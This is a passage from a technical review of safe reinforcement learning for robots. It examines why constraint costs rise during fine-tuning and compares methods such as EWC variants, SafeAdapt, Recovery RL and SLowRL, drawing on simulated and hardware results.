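$$\Delta J_c\approx\alpha\,\nabla J_c\cdot\nabla J_r=\alpha\lambda\,\|\nabla J_c\|^2.$$

With a step size of 0.05, a multiplier of 2 and a squared cost-gradient norm of 3, one step raises the cost by about 0.3. It raises the reward by about 0.6, because the multiplier is the reward gained per unit of added cost. If the gradients stayed roughly the same, ten such steps would raise the cost from the budget of 25 to about 28.

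The calculation assumes small steps, exact gradients, a single active constraint, and rewards and costs that vary smoothly with the weights. Some optimisers rescale each weight's step by its own positive factor, which changes how much the cost rises, but it still rises. Training usually stops near the optimum rather than exactly at it, and cost still rises there as long as the angle between the reward and cost gradients is less than 90°. With several active constraints, a step that increases reward can lower one cost, but it must raise at least one other.

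If the constraint is inactive at the optimum, a small step on reward from there has almost no effect on cost. For example, a damaged robot that cannot reach its speed limit can maximise reward without regard to the limit, so its multiplier and reward gradient are both zero at the optimum.

The argument also fails under new dynamics, because both gradients change and the policy is no longer optimal. Further training on reward may then raise or lower the cost. If a cart loses time whenever it skids past the line, training it to finish sooner on a wet floor could also teach it to brake earlier.

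### Trading, overwriting and outdated behaviour

According to the gradient argument, a policy gives up safety for reward because its training objective favours doing so. Two other causes can produce a similar rise in cost.

One cause of this loss is that new training overwrites learned behaviour. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, distinguish the states an agent visits early in fine-tuning from those it reaches only later. The same weights control behaviour in both, so training on the early states can ruin good behaviour in the later ones. In one example, a simulated arm that could already pick up and place objects first had to open a drawer, and it forgot how to handle the objects before it learned to open the drawer.

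These experiments measured task performance, but safe behaviour may be especially easy to lose. A safe policy rarely enters dangerous states, so fine-tuning provides little practice in handling them. Suppose a cart moves at 1 m/s while the floor is slippery. It needs 17 cm to stop and learns to brake 20 cm before the line, without ever overrunning it. If the network applies the new braking point at every speed, the cart will overrun by 57 cm when the floor dries and the cart returns to 3 m/s.

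The other cause is outdated behaviour. A cart that still brakes 1 m before the line has kept its learned behaviour, but on a slippery floor it needs 1.53 m to stop. In work on LILAC+, Tomashevskiy distinguishes constraints that no longer describe what is safe from correct constraints that arrive too late for the agent to adapt.

To tell these causes apart, the engineer can save the old policy before fine-tuning and make two test runs with learning switched off:

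| Cause | Old policy in the new environment | Updated policy in the old environment |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated behaviour | Exceeds the budget | May still meet the budget |
| Overwriting | May meet the budget | Exceeds the budget, usually without extra reward |
| Trading | May meet the budget | Exceeds the budget, often with extra reward |

More than one cause can be present, and a policy that accepts higher cost for more reward on a new floor may get little reward on the old one. A third run can help, in which the engineer repeats the fine-tuning with cost in the objective. This should remove violations caused by that trade-off, but it would not restore safe behaviour in situations that the fine-tuning never covers. The policy also needs some way to recognise the old environment, unless one behaviour is safe in both.

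### A return test on safety

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, returned updated policies to their old environment and measured safety directly. They trained an agent to cross a 4 × 4 frozen lake without falling into a hole, then fine-tuned it with PPO on a lake with the holes in other places. All the fine-tuned agents reached the goal on the second lake. Back on the first, they gave these averages over ten seeds:

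| Policy | Critical states handled safely | Safe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

A critical state is one where at least one action could lead into a hole. Plain fine-tuning made the policy lose its safe behavior in only 12% of these states, but that was enough to make 90% of episodes unsafe.

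The best explanation is that fine-tuning overwrote what the agent had learned on the first lake. The agent's input identified the lake, so it could have behaved differently on each one. Its reward on the first lake also fell to zero, so it had not given up safety for reward there.

In a second grid world, where the agent must avoid poisoned apples, plain fine-tuning made the policy unsafe in 7% of critical states, but every episode remained safe. The agent's route did not pass through those states, so counting violations would not have revealed the problem. Both tests changed where the hazards were but not how the agent moves.

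### Elastic weight consolidation and its safe variants

Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, discourages changes to weights that mattered for an earlier task. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,\qquad F_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\Big(\frac{\partial\log\pi_{\theta^*}(a_n\mid s_n)}{\partial\theta_i}\Big)^2.$$

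Here $\theta^*$ holds the weights at the end of the old task, and $\kappa$ sets the penalty's strength. The importance $F_i$ measures how strongly weight $i$ affects the old policy's action probabilities. With $\kappa=10$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the loss if its importance is 4, but only 0.002 if it is 0.04.

Cost does not appear in this formula. If the old policy ran too fast, EWC protects the weights that made it run too fast.

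Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025) demonstrated this loss in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, using five seeds and the speed-limited cheetah and ant, which lose and regain limbs at announced times. The researchers chose such drastic damage because a single policy could handle milder changes, such as different mass or friction. With the intact cheetah, PPO with EWC had a total cost of 25,044, compared with 787 for CPO.

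The proposed remedy, Safe EWC, keeps the EWC penalty and replaces the reward $r$ with $r-\beta c$, where $c$ is the cost of the step and $\beta=5$. It lowered the intact cheetah's total cost to 680.

In the larger 2026 study, Coursey and colleagues added a variant called Cost-Fisher EWC. It multiplies each sample's contribution to $F_i$ by $1/(1+c_n)$, without changing the reward, so the penalty mainly protects weights used in low-cost steps. The table gives the cheetah's results, with standard deviations across seeds and tasks. CPPO-PID is PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. Reward forgetting is the reward lost on returning to a task, relative to the reward gained by learning it.

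| Algorithm | Total cost | Final reward | Reward forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7,368 ± 2,759 | 2,079 | 0.242 |
| PPO with EWC | 6,423 ± 3,476 | 2,037 | 0.242 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 6,294 ± 3,417 | 2,067 | 0.221 |
| PPO-Lag | 831 ± 453 | 1,554 | 0.284 |
| CPPO-PID | 577 ± 281 | 1,488 | 0.242 |
| CPO | 496 ± 110 | 1,536 | 0.588 |
| Safe EWC | 393 ± 452 | 1,631 | 0.180 |

Safe EWC has the lowest average cost, but its standard deviation is larger than its mean and much larger than its lead over CPO. The two studies also have opposite rankings for the cheetah without its front leg. Safe EWC had a total cost of 17 and CPO 630 in the 2025 study, but Safe EWC had 359 and CPO 39 in the 2026 study.

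The ant results give stronger support. Safe EWC's total cost was 312 ± 66, compared with 886 ± 86 for CPO, and the two earned almost the same reward. Part of this difference may come from their objectives, since CPO's does not reward reducing cost below its limit of 25, while Safe EWC's penalises every unit of cost.

Constraint costs rose just after the robots changed, although the speed limit stayed the same. About 90% of PPO's total cost with the cheetah came from the intact robot, which is fast enough to break the limit easily, rather than the damaged one. When a leg is restored, movements learned for the damaged body may suddenly produce too much speed. This would mean that the current behaviour is outdated and that the earlier behaviour for the intact body has been overwritten. Both studies measure forgetting by reward, so their forgetting scores don't measure how much safety was lost.

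### Why protecting low-cost weights did not keep costs down

Cost-Fisher EWC reduced the cheetah's total cost by only 2% compared with ordinary EWC, and slightly increased the ant's. The simplest explanation is that its training objective still contains only reward. Lowering a weight's importance lets it change more freely, but the reward gradient determines the direction of the change. If running faster increases reward, the freed weights can make the robot run even faster.

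The adjustment is also weak for these robots. Each step has a cost of 0 or 1, so a step that violates the limit counts half as much as a safe one. If every step in a sample did so, all the importance values would halve, which would have the same effect as halving $\kappa$.

A stronger adjustment did not help in the coffee-mug tasks, where the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a step with the mug lying flat counts only 1/91 as much as a step with it upright. Cost-Fisher EWC had a total cost of 126,259, close to ordinary EWC's 130,253 and higher than plain PPO's 112,210.

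Like A-Lag's cost head, the method uses only immediate cost. It fully protects the weights that let a cart coast too close to the line, because the cost is incurred only later, when the cart overruns the line. A better importance measure would use expected future cost, but it would still need a training objective that discourages violations.

Safe EWC's objective includes a cost penalty, which probably accounts for most of its advantage. Adding EWC alone to PPO lowered the cheetah's cost by 13% and raised the ant's by 20%, while adding the cost penalty as well cut both by more than 90%. Neither study tested PPO with only the cost penalty, so they do not show how much EWC contributes to safety.

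Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the observed cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The published results match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit. The researchers suggest that the cost term was too weak, but a simpler explanation is that an observed cost is a fixed number, so its derivative with respect to the weights is zero and it cannot affect the update.

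### Whether CPO forgot its constraint

Coursey and colleagues conclude that CPO catastrophically forgets its adherence to the constraint when the reward changes. The main evidence is that its cost jumped when the coffee-mug tasks changed from faucet to button, and jumped again when the same change recurred. Safe EWC showed no such jump.

The first jump is weak evidence of forgetting. CPO had never practised pushing the button, so it could not have forgotten how to do so safely. The arm may have knocked the mug only because it was exploring a new route.

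The second jump is more informative because CPO had already learned the button task. However, the goal changed along with the reward, and CPO was still learning. One could test the claim by freezing the policy at the end of each task, running it in the earlier tasks, and recording the cost before any further update.

The totals for each task also weaken the contrast. On the button task, Safe EWC had a total cost of 42,172, about five times CPO's 8,388, although both figures vary widely between seeds. By the end of training, CPO always succeeded at this task, while Safe EWC succeeded 39% of the time. Across all three tasks, the success rates were 85% for CPO and 14% for Safe EWC. A robot that seldom completes its task may avoid some accidents even if it has retained nothing it learned about safety.

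The experiments therefore establish that violations can rise at a change of task, but not that CPO forgot how to avoid them.

### Separating cost from retention

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, ran the comparison that the limb studies lack. They trained a robot arm in a simulator with widely varied physics to reach four targets without hitting its joint limits. They then adapted it to one target at a time, both on the real arm and in a more realistic simulation, with 100 episodes per target and five seeds. Fine-tuning used reward alone or reward and cost, each with and without EWC:

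| Objective | Without EWC | With EWC |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Violated joint limits | Violated joint limits |
| Reward and cost | Safe on average, but worse on other targets | Safe on average, and kept its skill on other targets |

When fine-tuned on reward alone, the arm learned to move faster and overshoot its target, and EWC did not prevent this. The arm met even a limit ten times stricter than the one used in original training when the objective also included cost. In this case, EWC helped it retain what it had learned about the other targets but slowed its adaptation.

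The violations under reward-only training are consistent with the gradient argument but are not a clean test of it, because the dynamics had also changed and the original policy hit a joint limit on some targets even before fine-tuning.

Including cost in the objective is not always enough. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) reports that standard safe algorithms often performed poorly when they started from a policy and value estimates learned from recorded data, and sometimes failed completely. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) studies the same general problem outside robotics, in language models whose safeguards can weaken after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

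### Replay and frozen safety critics

Replay keeps old experience in the training data. One version stores states together with the old policy's actions and penalises the new policy for choosing differently in those states. Wołczyk and colleagues tested this version on a simulated arm, which completed a four-stage sequence 80% of the time. Plain fine-tuning did hardly better than training from scratch, and EWC fell between plain fine-tuning and this form of replay. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) also warns that an agent can rapidly lose learned abilities when its original data are deleted.

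To preserve safety, the stored data should include states near hazards and their costs, even if the policy rarely visits them. There is still little evidence for this kind of replay. Coursey and colleagues (2026) tested a general replay method that mixes equal amounts of old and new experience. On the cheetah, its total cost was only 667, but its reward was about a quarter of PPO's, so the low cost may mostly reflect slow running. On the other robots, the method ran out of memory.

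Replay can also preserve the wrong behaviour. If the cart brakes 1 m before the line in the stored data, replaying that data will cause overruns on a slippery floor. The network needs a context input to keep both the old response and one suited to the slippery floor, and to choose between them.

A frozen safety critic stores an estimate of danger in a separate network that fine-tuning cannot overwrite. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains such a critic in advance. During fine-tuning, the critic restricts the actions used to collect data, and its risk estimate enters the policy's objective through a multiplier. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) and MESA switch to a recovery policy when the predicted risk is too high. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) instead transfers a policy that learned safety in a source task without rewards.

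Freezing the critic prevents fine-tuning from overwriting what it learned, but a frozen critic can rate dangerous actions as safe after the physics changes, as can a safety filter that assumes the old friction. To avoid this, the critic would have to take the new context as an input or continue learning from new data.

### Staying close to a safe policy

Another approach limits how far fine-tuning can take the policy from one already known to be safe. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, require that no action become more than $\alpha$ times as likely as under the safe policy. If the safe policy violates its constraint with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in an episode of $T$ steps, the new policy's probability is at most

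$$\varepsilon\,\alpha^T.$$

They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. With $\varepsilon=0.009$, $T=21$ and $\alpha=1.12$, the bound is about 10%, and the robot reached its goal only 2% faster. At $\alpha=1.25$ the bound is almost 100%, although a bound estimated from 1,000 test episodes stayed near 2.5%. For an episode of 1,000 steps, keeping the bound near 10% would require an $\alpha$ of at most about 1.0024, which leaves almost no room to learn.

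The formula also assumes unchanged dynamics. A more general form of the theorem allows them to change, as long as no combination of action and next state becomes more than $\alpha$ times as likely. If the cart moves deterministically, a drop in friction produces next states that were impossible before, so no finite $\alpha$ satisfies the condition. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) gives a related cost bound for policies that stay close to the behaviour in a recorded dataset.

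SafeAdapt limits the policy's weights instead of its action probabilities. It calculates a range for each weight within which the policy still chooses a safe action in every critical state of the old environment. After each update, it moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest value in the range. To certify a state with three safe actions, it requires their combined probability to exceed 0.75. At least one of them must then have a probability above 0.25, while all unsafe actions together have less than 0.25, so the most likely action is safe.

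Anisimov and colleagues prove that every updated policy remains safe in the old environment. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, a complete list of unsafe actions, a safe starting policy, and a controller that always takes its most likely action. An agent that explores by sampling actions can still choose an unsafe one. The theorem does not guarantee that any policy within the allowed ranges performs well on the new task, and new-task performance dropped slightly on an 8 × 8 lake.

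*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) also corrects updates that would make the policy unsafe, but checks the constraint at sampled points. In a simple curve-fitting example, the fitted curve followed the target where that was safe and stayed at the constraint boundary elsewhere. Low-rank updates, covered in the next section, also restrict how the weights can change.

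All these limits are most useful when the old behaviour is still safe or the old environment is likely to return. They can do harm when the old behaviour is outdated. For example, if a limit keeps the cart's braking point within 30 cm of the original 1 m, the cart can start braking at most 1.3 m before the line. It needs 1.53 m to stop on the slippery floor, so it would overrun the line every time, however long it trained.

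## Fine-tuning simulation-trained policies on real robots

Many of the fine-tuning experiments above ran in simulation, where a fall does no damage. Learning from scratch on a real robot is rarely practical. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait. That would take months of continuous operation, with people resetting the robot and watching for accidents. Engineers therefore train in simulation and make only the final corrections on the real robot.

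### What the simulator supplies

A simulation-trained policy provides a starting behaviour. It usually comes with a critic, a network that predicts future reward and so determines which actions training will reinforce, and sometimes with a safety critic, which predicts constraint violations. The policy and both critics can be wrong on a real robot.

Behaviour learned in simulation can fail on a real robot because the simulator models contact or friction badly. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three machines. Before fine-tuning, a Franka robot arm found a cube but often failed to grasp it, and a race car overshot its parking spot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) also lists communication delays and safety mechanisms that the policy never met in simulation as causes of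 failure. A delay alone can cause a failure. If the cart's brakes respond 0.1 seconds late, the cart travels another 30 cm, so a policy that used to stop it 23 cm short of the line now overruns by 7 cm.

A wrong critic does its damage during training. It may overestimate the value of some action because that action worked in the simulator. The update then makes the action more likely, which takes the robot into situations that the critic knows even less about. As, Tirumala and colleagues call this a downward spiral. They approximate the resulting error in one policy update as at most

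$$\beta\,\|C\|\,q^{M}\,\|e\|,$$

where $e$ is the critic's error, $q<1$ is the share of it that survives each critic update, $M$ is the number of critic updates before the policy update, $C$ measures how strongly the policy update depends on the critic, and $\beta$ is the policy's learning rate. If $q$ is 0.95, then 95% of the error remains after one critic update and 36% after 20. On all three robots, training was unstable when the policy changed after every critic update. It succeeded when the policy changed once per 20 critic updates and with a lower learning rate.

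The same reasoning applies to a safety critic. If the critic underestimates the risk of a high-reward action, training will favour that action.

### A fine-tuning session

Details vary, but a careful session on a robot usually goes through these steps:

1. **Zero-shot trial.** Run the policy unchanged and record its reward and cost. A cautious starting policy makes this safer. SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, produces one by adding a penalty to the cost wherever randomised simulators disagree about the next state.
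2. **Guarded data collection.** Keep running the policy behind some protection, such as software limits on the joints, a recovery policy or a person with a stop button. As, Tirumala and colleagues collected five episodes with the four-legged robot and the car, and 20 with the arm, before the first update. This gave the critic some real data to learn from.
3. **Limited update.** Change the policy a little, with cost in the objective.
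4. **Check.** Compare the new policy with the old one while learning is off.
5. **Repeat**, or return to the last policy that passed.

Checking a fine-tuned policy for constraint violations can take as long as the training. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes contain a violation, engineers need about 300 episodes without one. At ten seconds each, that is 50 minutes of robot motion for a single policy, so engineers can rarely test every intermediate version this thoroughly.

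### Recovery RL

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) presented an early design for guarded learning on hardware. MESA later used this method to switch to a recovery policy whenever the safety critic's discounted estimate of risk exceeded a threshold.

The task policy needs to learn from these interventions. If the recovery policy replaces action $a$ with action $b$, the algorithm stores the outcome for the task policy as if $a$ had caused it. The task policy can then learn that proposing $a$ leads to a detour. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed a simulated task of pulling out a block without toppling others. The safety critic learns from the action the robot actually took.

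In the hardware test of Recovery RL, a da Vinci surgical robot had to use camera images to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles. Over three runs, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. However, it learned the task on the robot instead of starting from a simulation-trained policy, and it needed examples of collisions first. To collect them, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered the instrument towards obstacles and recorded 6,000 transitions. The results do not count the 649 violations in this data.

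During online learning on the robot, every violation occurred while the task policy was in control, so the critic had not triggered the recovery policy in time. In the simulated block task, more than 95% of violations occurred after the recovery policy had taken over, so the switch usually happened but did not prevent the violation. With the robot's settings, a collision that is certain at the next step has a true risk of 0.55, eleven times the threshold of 0.05. Either the critic badly underestimated the risk or the collisions were hard to foresee.

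### SLowRL and rank-one updates

Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *SLowRL*, fine-tune a walking policy by changing very little of it. They freeze the weights $W_0$ of each layer and add a small trainable adapter beside them, so that an input $x$ produces

$$h=W_0x+BAx.$$

This technique, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), comes from work on large language models. With rank one, $A$ is a single row and $B$ is a single column. The adapter multiplies the input by $A$ to get one number, then adds $B$, scaled by that number, to the layer's output. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, while its rank-one adapter has 1,024. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted policy initially behaves exactly like the original.

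A safety trigger checks the robot's state at every step. If it predicts a violation, such as too much tilt, a recovery policy takes over and returns the robot to a stable stance. Daneshmand and colleagues trained this recovery policy in simulation with varied mass, friction and pushes, and used the same one for every task. They defined the safe region by hand because boundaries learned in simulation did not match the real robot.

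The experiments used the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, for trotting and jumping. The headline result, a 46.5% cut in fine-tuning time compared with updating all weights by PPO, comes entirely from simulation. Daneshmand and colleagues trained the policies in one physics simulator and fine-tuned them in another, where SLowRL saved 38% of the time for trotting and 55% for jumping, which average to the headline figure.

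SLowRL's hardware results cover only the jump. In 60 minutes on the robot, SLowRL raised the mean reward from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the same trigger levelled off near −15. The contact pattern of the feet also became 9% more consistent.

The failure counts, which include falls, collisions and joint-limit violations, are averages over four seeds:

| | All weights | Rank-one adapters |
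|---|---|---|
| No trigger | Trot 14.25, jump 69 | Not tested |
| Trigger and recovery policy | Trot 7.5, jump 17.5 | Trot 0, jump 2 |

These numbers are from the paper's table. The text instead gives 27 jump failures for full fine-tuning with the trigger and none for SLowRL in any seed. The table is probably more reliable, because the text also has an unfilled "x" where the 69 should be.

Daneshmand and colleagues do not state whether the failures happened in simulation or on the robot. The trotting figures are probably simulated, since there are no other hardware results for trotting. The 69 jump failures are probably simulated too, because the only full fine-tuning the paper reports on the robot used the trigger. Therefore, no failure count that clearly comes from hardware supports the claim of near-zero violations.

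### Low rank or the trigger

When all weights were trainable, adding the trigger removed 47% of the trotting failures and 75% of the jumping failures. With the trigger, switching to rank-one adapters removed all of the remaining trotting failures and 89% of the remaining jumping failures. Both parts seem to help, but the results don't include adapters without a trigger, so they don't show whether low-rank adaptation is safe by itself.

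There is some evidence that low rank contributes to safety. The change in action from one step to the next fell by 89% during SLowRL's trotting runs, compared with 39% for full fine-tuning, and smoother commands are easier on the motors. But rank limits only the direction of an update. Doubling $B$ doubles the adapter's effect without changing its rank, so a rank-one update can still make a robot fall. The adapters were also trained with a learning rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning and reached good performance sooner, which could have reduced falls by shortening the period of poor control.

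The time saved is more likely due to the smaller number of weights than to fewer falls and restarts, the explanation Daneshmand and colleagues give. In their comparison, full fine-tuning learned about equally fast with and without the trigger, although the trigger greatly reduced its failures. Rank one also learned faster than ranks two, four and eight in 75-minute runs, and none of them overtook it in 230-minute runs. All the tests were on flat ground, and stairs or debris might need a higher rank.

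Training failed to converge when the critic was frozen and only the policy had adapters. The critic's final error was about 30 times as large as when both had adapters. This agrees with the downward spiral that As, Tirumala and colleagues describe.

### Constrained adaptation of a robot arm

Josifovski and colleagues, whose reaching task the previous section covered, let all the weights change but combine EWC with an update that includes cost. This update depends on how the current cost compares with the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.12, with a slack of 0.03 on each side:

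- Above 0.15, the update only lowers cost.
- Below 0.09, it only raises reward.
- In between, it combines the two directions. If they conflict, meaning that the angle between them is more than 90°, it first removes from each the part that works against the other.

This is gentler than an abrupt switch at the limit, but it responds to an average over ten episodes, so it cannot stop a dangerous movement in progress. For that, the arm relied on software limits that ended an episode as soon as a joint reached its limit and capped joint speed at 20° per second, or 2° per time step.

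Josifovski and colleagues also tested a harder task on the real arm, a KUKA LBR iiwa 14. The arm had to position its gripper around a box without hitting the stand or reaching a joint limit. The joint limits were 10° short of the mechanical ones, so the arm could violate the constraint without damaging its joints. After 100 adaptation episodes of up to 20 seconds each, grasp success rose from 20% to 60%, and the average cost in tests fell to zero. In a realistic simulation, success rose from 20% to 40%. All these success rates are multiples of 20%, so each could come from as few as five test grasps, and the improvement could be partly luck.

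The method assumes that the real arm's physics lies within the range covered in simulation, and it cannot detect when this is false. If a worn gearbox pushed the arm's physics outside that range, the method would treat the change as a small mismatch.

### A guide that takes over after the first cost

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, first train a safe guide policy in a source environment. The guide gets no task reward, but it gets a bonus for moving so that it does not stand still. A student policy then learns the task in the new environment. The student acts until the first cost of an episode, and the guide controls the rest. While the student is unsafe, it also gets a bonus for behaving like the guide.

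To prepare the guide for different physics, Zubia and colleagues disturb its actions during training. With random noise of strength $\alpha$, the robot executes

$$(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{guide}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{noise}}.$$

A robot that stays safe when its commands go slightly wrong may also stay safe when it is heavier or its wheels slip. The guides were tested on a simulated robot in three environments, with 64 combinations of mass and friction, both between 0.5 and 1.5 times their original values. The budgets in these environments were 5, 8 and 25.

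| Environment | No noise: average cost | Worst cost | Noise of 0.29: average cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 317 | 805 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Five moving hazards | 269 | 863 | 18 | 96 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases | 89 | 537 | 168 | 859 |

Training with noise made the guide safe in the simplest environment. In the second and third environments, the hazards change position between epochs. Noise greatly improved the guide in the second, but its worst cost was still 12 times the budget. In the third, the guide trained with noise did worse. Each noise level had only one batch of guides, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

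A guide can be safe itself and still do little to make the student safer. In the first environment, the guide in the table had low costs under all 64 combinations, but it hardly reduced the student's early costs in the worst of them. In the second environment, the same noise level worked well. With 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, the student's cost in the first epoch was nearly 100% lower than that of a policy learning from scratch.

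According to the accompanying theorem, a guide that is safe under every sufficiently small change of dynamics in the source environment is also safe in the target environment. The theorem assumes that both environments have the same actions, that the possible target dynamics are bounded, and that the guide receives everything relevant to cost. It does not give the noise level needed, and such a guide may not exist for large changes.

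The theorem also covers only the guide, but the student acts first in every episode. If the student makes the cart overrun once and the guide then brakes 2.3 m before the line at every later stop, the episode has one overrun, within the budget of 5. But a heavy robot that has driven into a hazard at speed incurs more cost at every step until the guide gets it out. The method was tested only in simulation, so its performance on real hardware is still unknown.

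### Time and failures on hardware

The hardware studies differ in what they adapt and in what protects the robot:

| Robot and task | What training changed | Protection | Practice on the robot | Failures reported during practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, jumping (SLowRL) | Rank-one adapters | Tilt trigger and recovery policy | 60 minutes | None clearly from the robot |
| KUKA arm, reaching four targets | All policy weights, with EWC | Joint limits, cost in the update | Up to 67 minutes | Average cost only |
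| KUKA arm, grasping | All policy weights, with EWC | Joint limits, stop on collision | Up to 33 minutes | None |
| Franka arm, lifting a cube | All policy weights | Human supervisor | About 10 minutes | None |
| da Vinci robot, reaching (Recovery RL) | All policy weights, from scratch | Safety critic and recovery policy | Not stated | Cumulative count for each run |
| Small car, avoiding an obstacle (SafeDPA) | Dynamics model and context network | Barrier-function filter | Short drives in circles | None, but 0% to 25% of test runs were unsafe |

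The KUKA times are upper limits calculated from the number and length of episodes, and they exclude resets. The table can't be used to rank the methods by safety, because only Recovery RL has a reported count of violations during training on the robot. These papers report success after adaptation far more often than the number of falls during it.

Updating all weights need not be slow. The Franka arm reached almost perfect success in about ten minutes, including resets, using soft actor-critic, which stores and reuses old experience. SLowRL uses PPO, which discards each batch after a few updates. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but reusing data may save as much time as low-rank updates. Daneshmand and colleagues plan to try data reuse. Combining it with low-rank updates would also test whether rank-one adapters still help when data are less scarce.

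### Costs that the robot cannot measure

A simulator can report every contact, but a real robot often has no sensor for the quantity its safety constraint depends on. The da Vinci robot could not measure collisions directly, so Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise them from the robot's current readings and joint positions. Collisions the network missed were left out of the violation count, and the safety critic was trained to treat those situations as safe.

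If the network detects 80% of violations and the cart's budget is 5, the measured cost has to stay below 4. This correction works only if the detection rate is known and constant. Fine-tuning can change that rate, because optimizing for reward may shift the policy towards violations the network misses.

As a substitute safety signal, tilt is easy to measure and warns of a fall, but it is a poor indicator of stress in a gearbox. The SLowRL experiments relied on a motion-capture system for the robot's position and velocity, so the same setup would not work outdoors. Joint angles are among the few safety quantities that a robot measures well, which makes the KUKA arm's constraint unusually easy to enforce.

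### Wear during fine-tuning

Training on a real robot can also change the dynamics that the policy is learning. Motors heat up, batteries drain and parts wear, and falls speed up the wear. An hour into a session, the earliest data may be slightly out of date.

Suppose fine-tuning moves the cart's braking point from a cautious 1.6 m to 0.8 m on a floor where the cart needs 0.77 m to stop. Worn wheels then reduce the friction coefficient from 0.6 to 0.5, and the cart needs 0.92 m. The fine-tuned policy now overruns by 12 cm at every stop, while the original would still stop in time. Fine-tuning for reward tends to use up the margin that protected the policy against the next change. The engineer can keep some of that margin by setting a stricter budget during adaptation, as Josifovski and colleagues did.

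Wear and temperature also distort the comparison between the old and new policies. If the engineer tests the old policy on a cold robot in the morning and the new one on a warm robot in the afternoon, any difference may come from the temperature. Alternating the two policies within one session avoids this.

### When not to adapt

If the policy already meets its budget, fine-tuning can only raise reward, and it puts the robot at risk. More simulation may raise reward without that risk. In experiments by As, Tirumala and colleagues, a walking policy for the Unitree Go1, trained in 8,192 randomised simulations, transferred well without any practice on the robot. The researchers had to narrow the range of speeds in training so that fine-tuning had something to improve. A policy trained in only 128 simulations looked equally good in simulation but was less stable on the robot.

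If the policy does fail during training, the number of failures matters. Suppose the old policy falls once in 10 hours of use and the adapted one would fall once in 50. Adaptation then prevents 0.08 falls per hour. If training causes 2 falls, the robot has to work for 25 hours before adaptation has prevented more falls than it caused. With 17.5 falls, it takes about 219 hours. If the change is temporary, such as a wet floor that will dry by evening, it may end before the robot has worked that long.

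Sometimes the robot cannot collect useful data. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a method that records a few runs on the robot, adjusts the simulator until it reproduces them, and continues training in the simulator instead of on the robot. The method failed on Digit, a two-legged robot, because Digit fell whenever the first policy made it walk backwards, so the recordings contained no valid backward walking for the simulator to match. Training directly on the robot would have started with the same falls.

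A policy can be unsafe even if it is left unchanged. The KUKA arm hit joint limits on some targets under its original policy. In such a case, the operator can still avoid those targets, lower the speed or take the robot out of service until someone improves the simulator.
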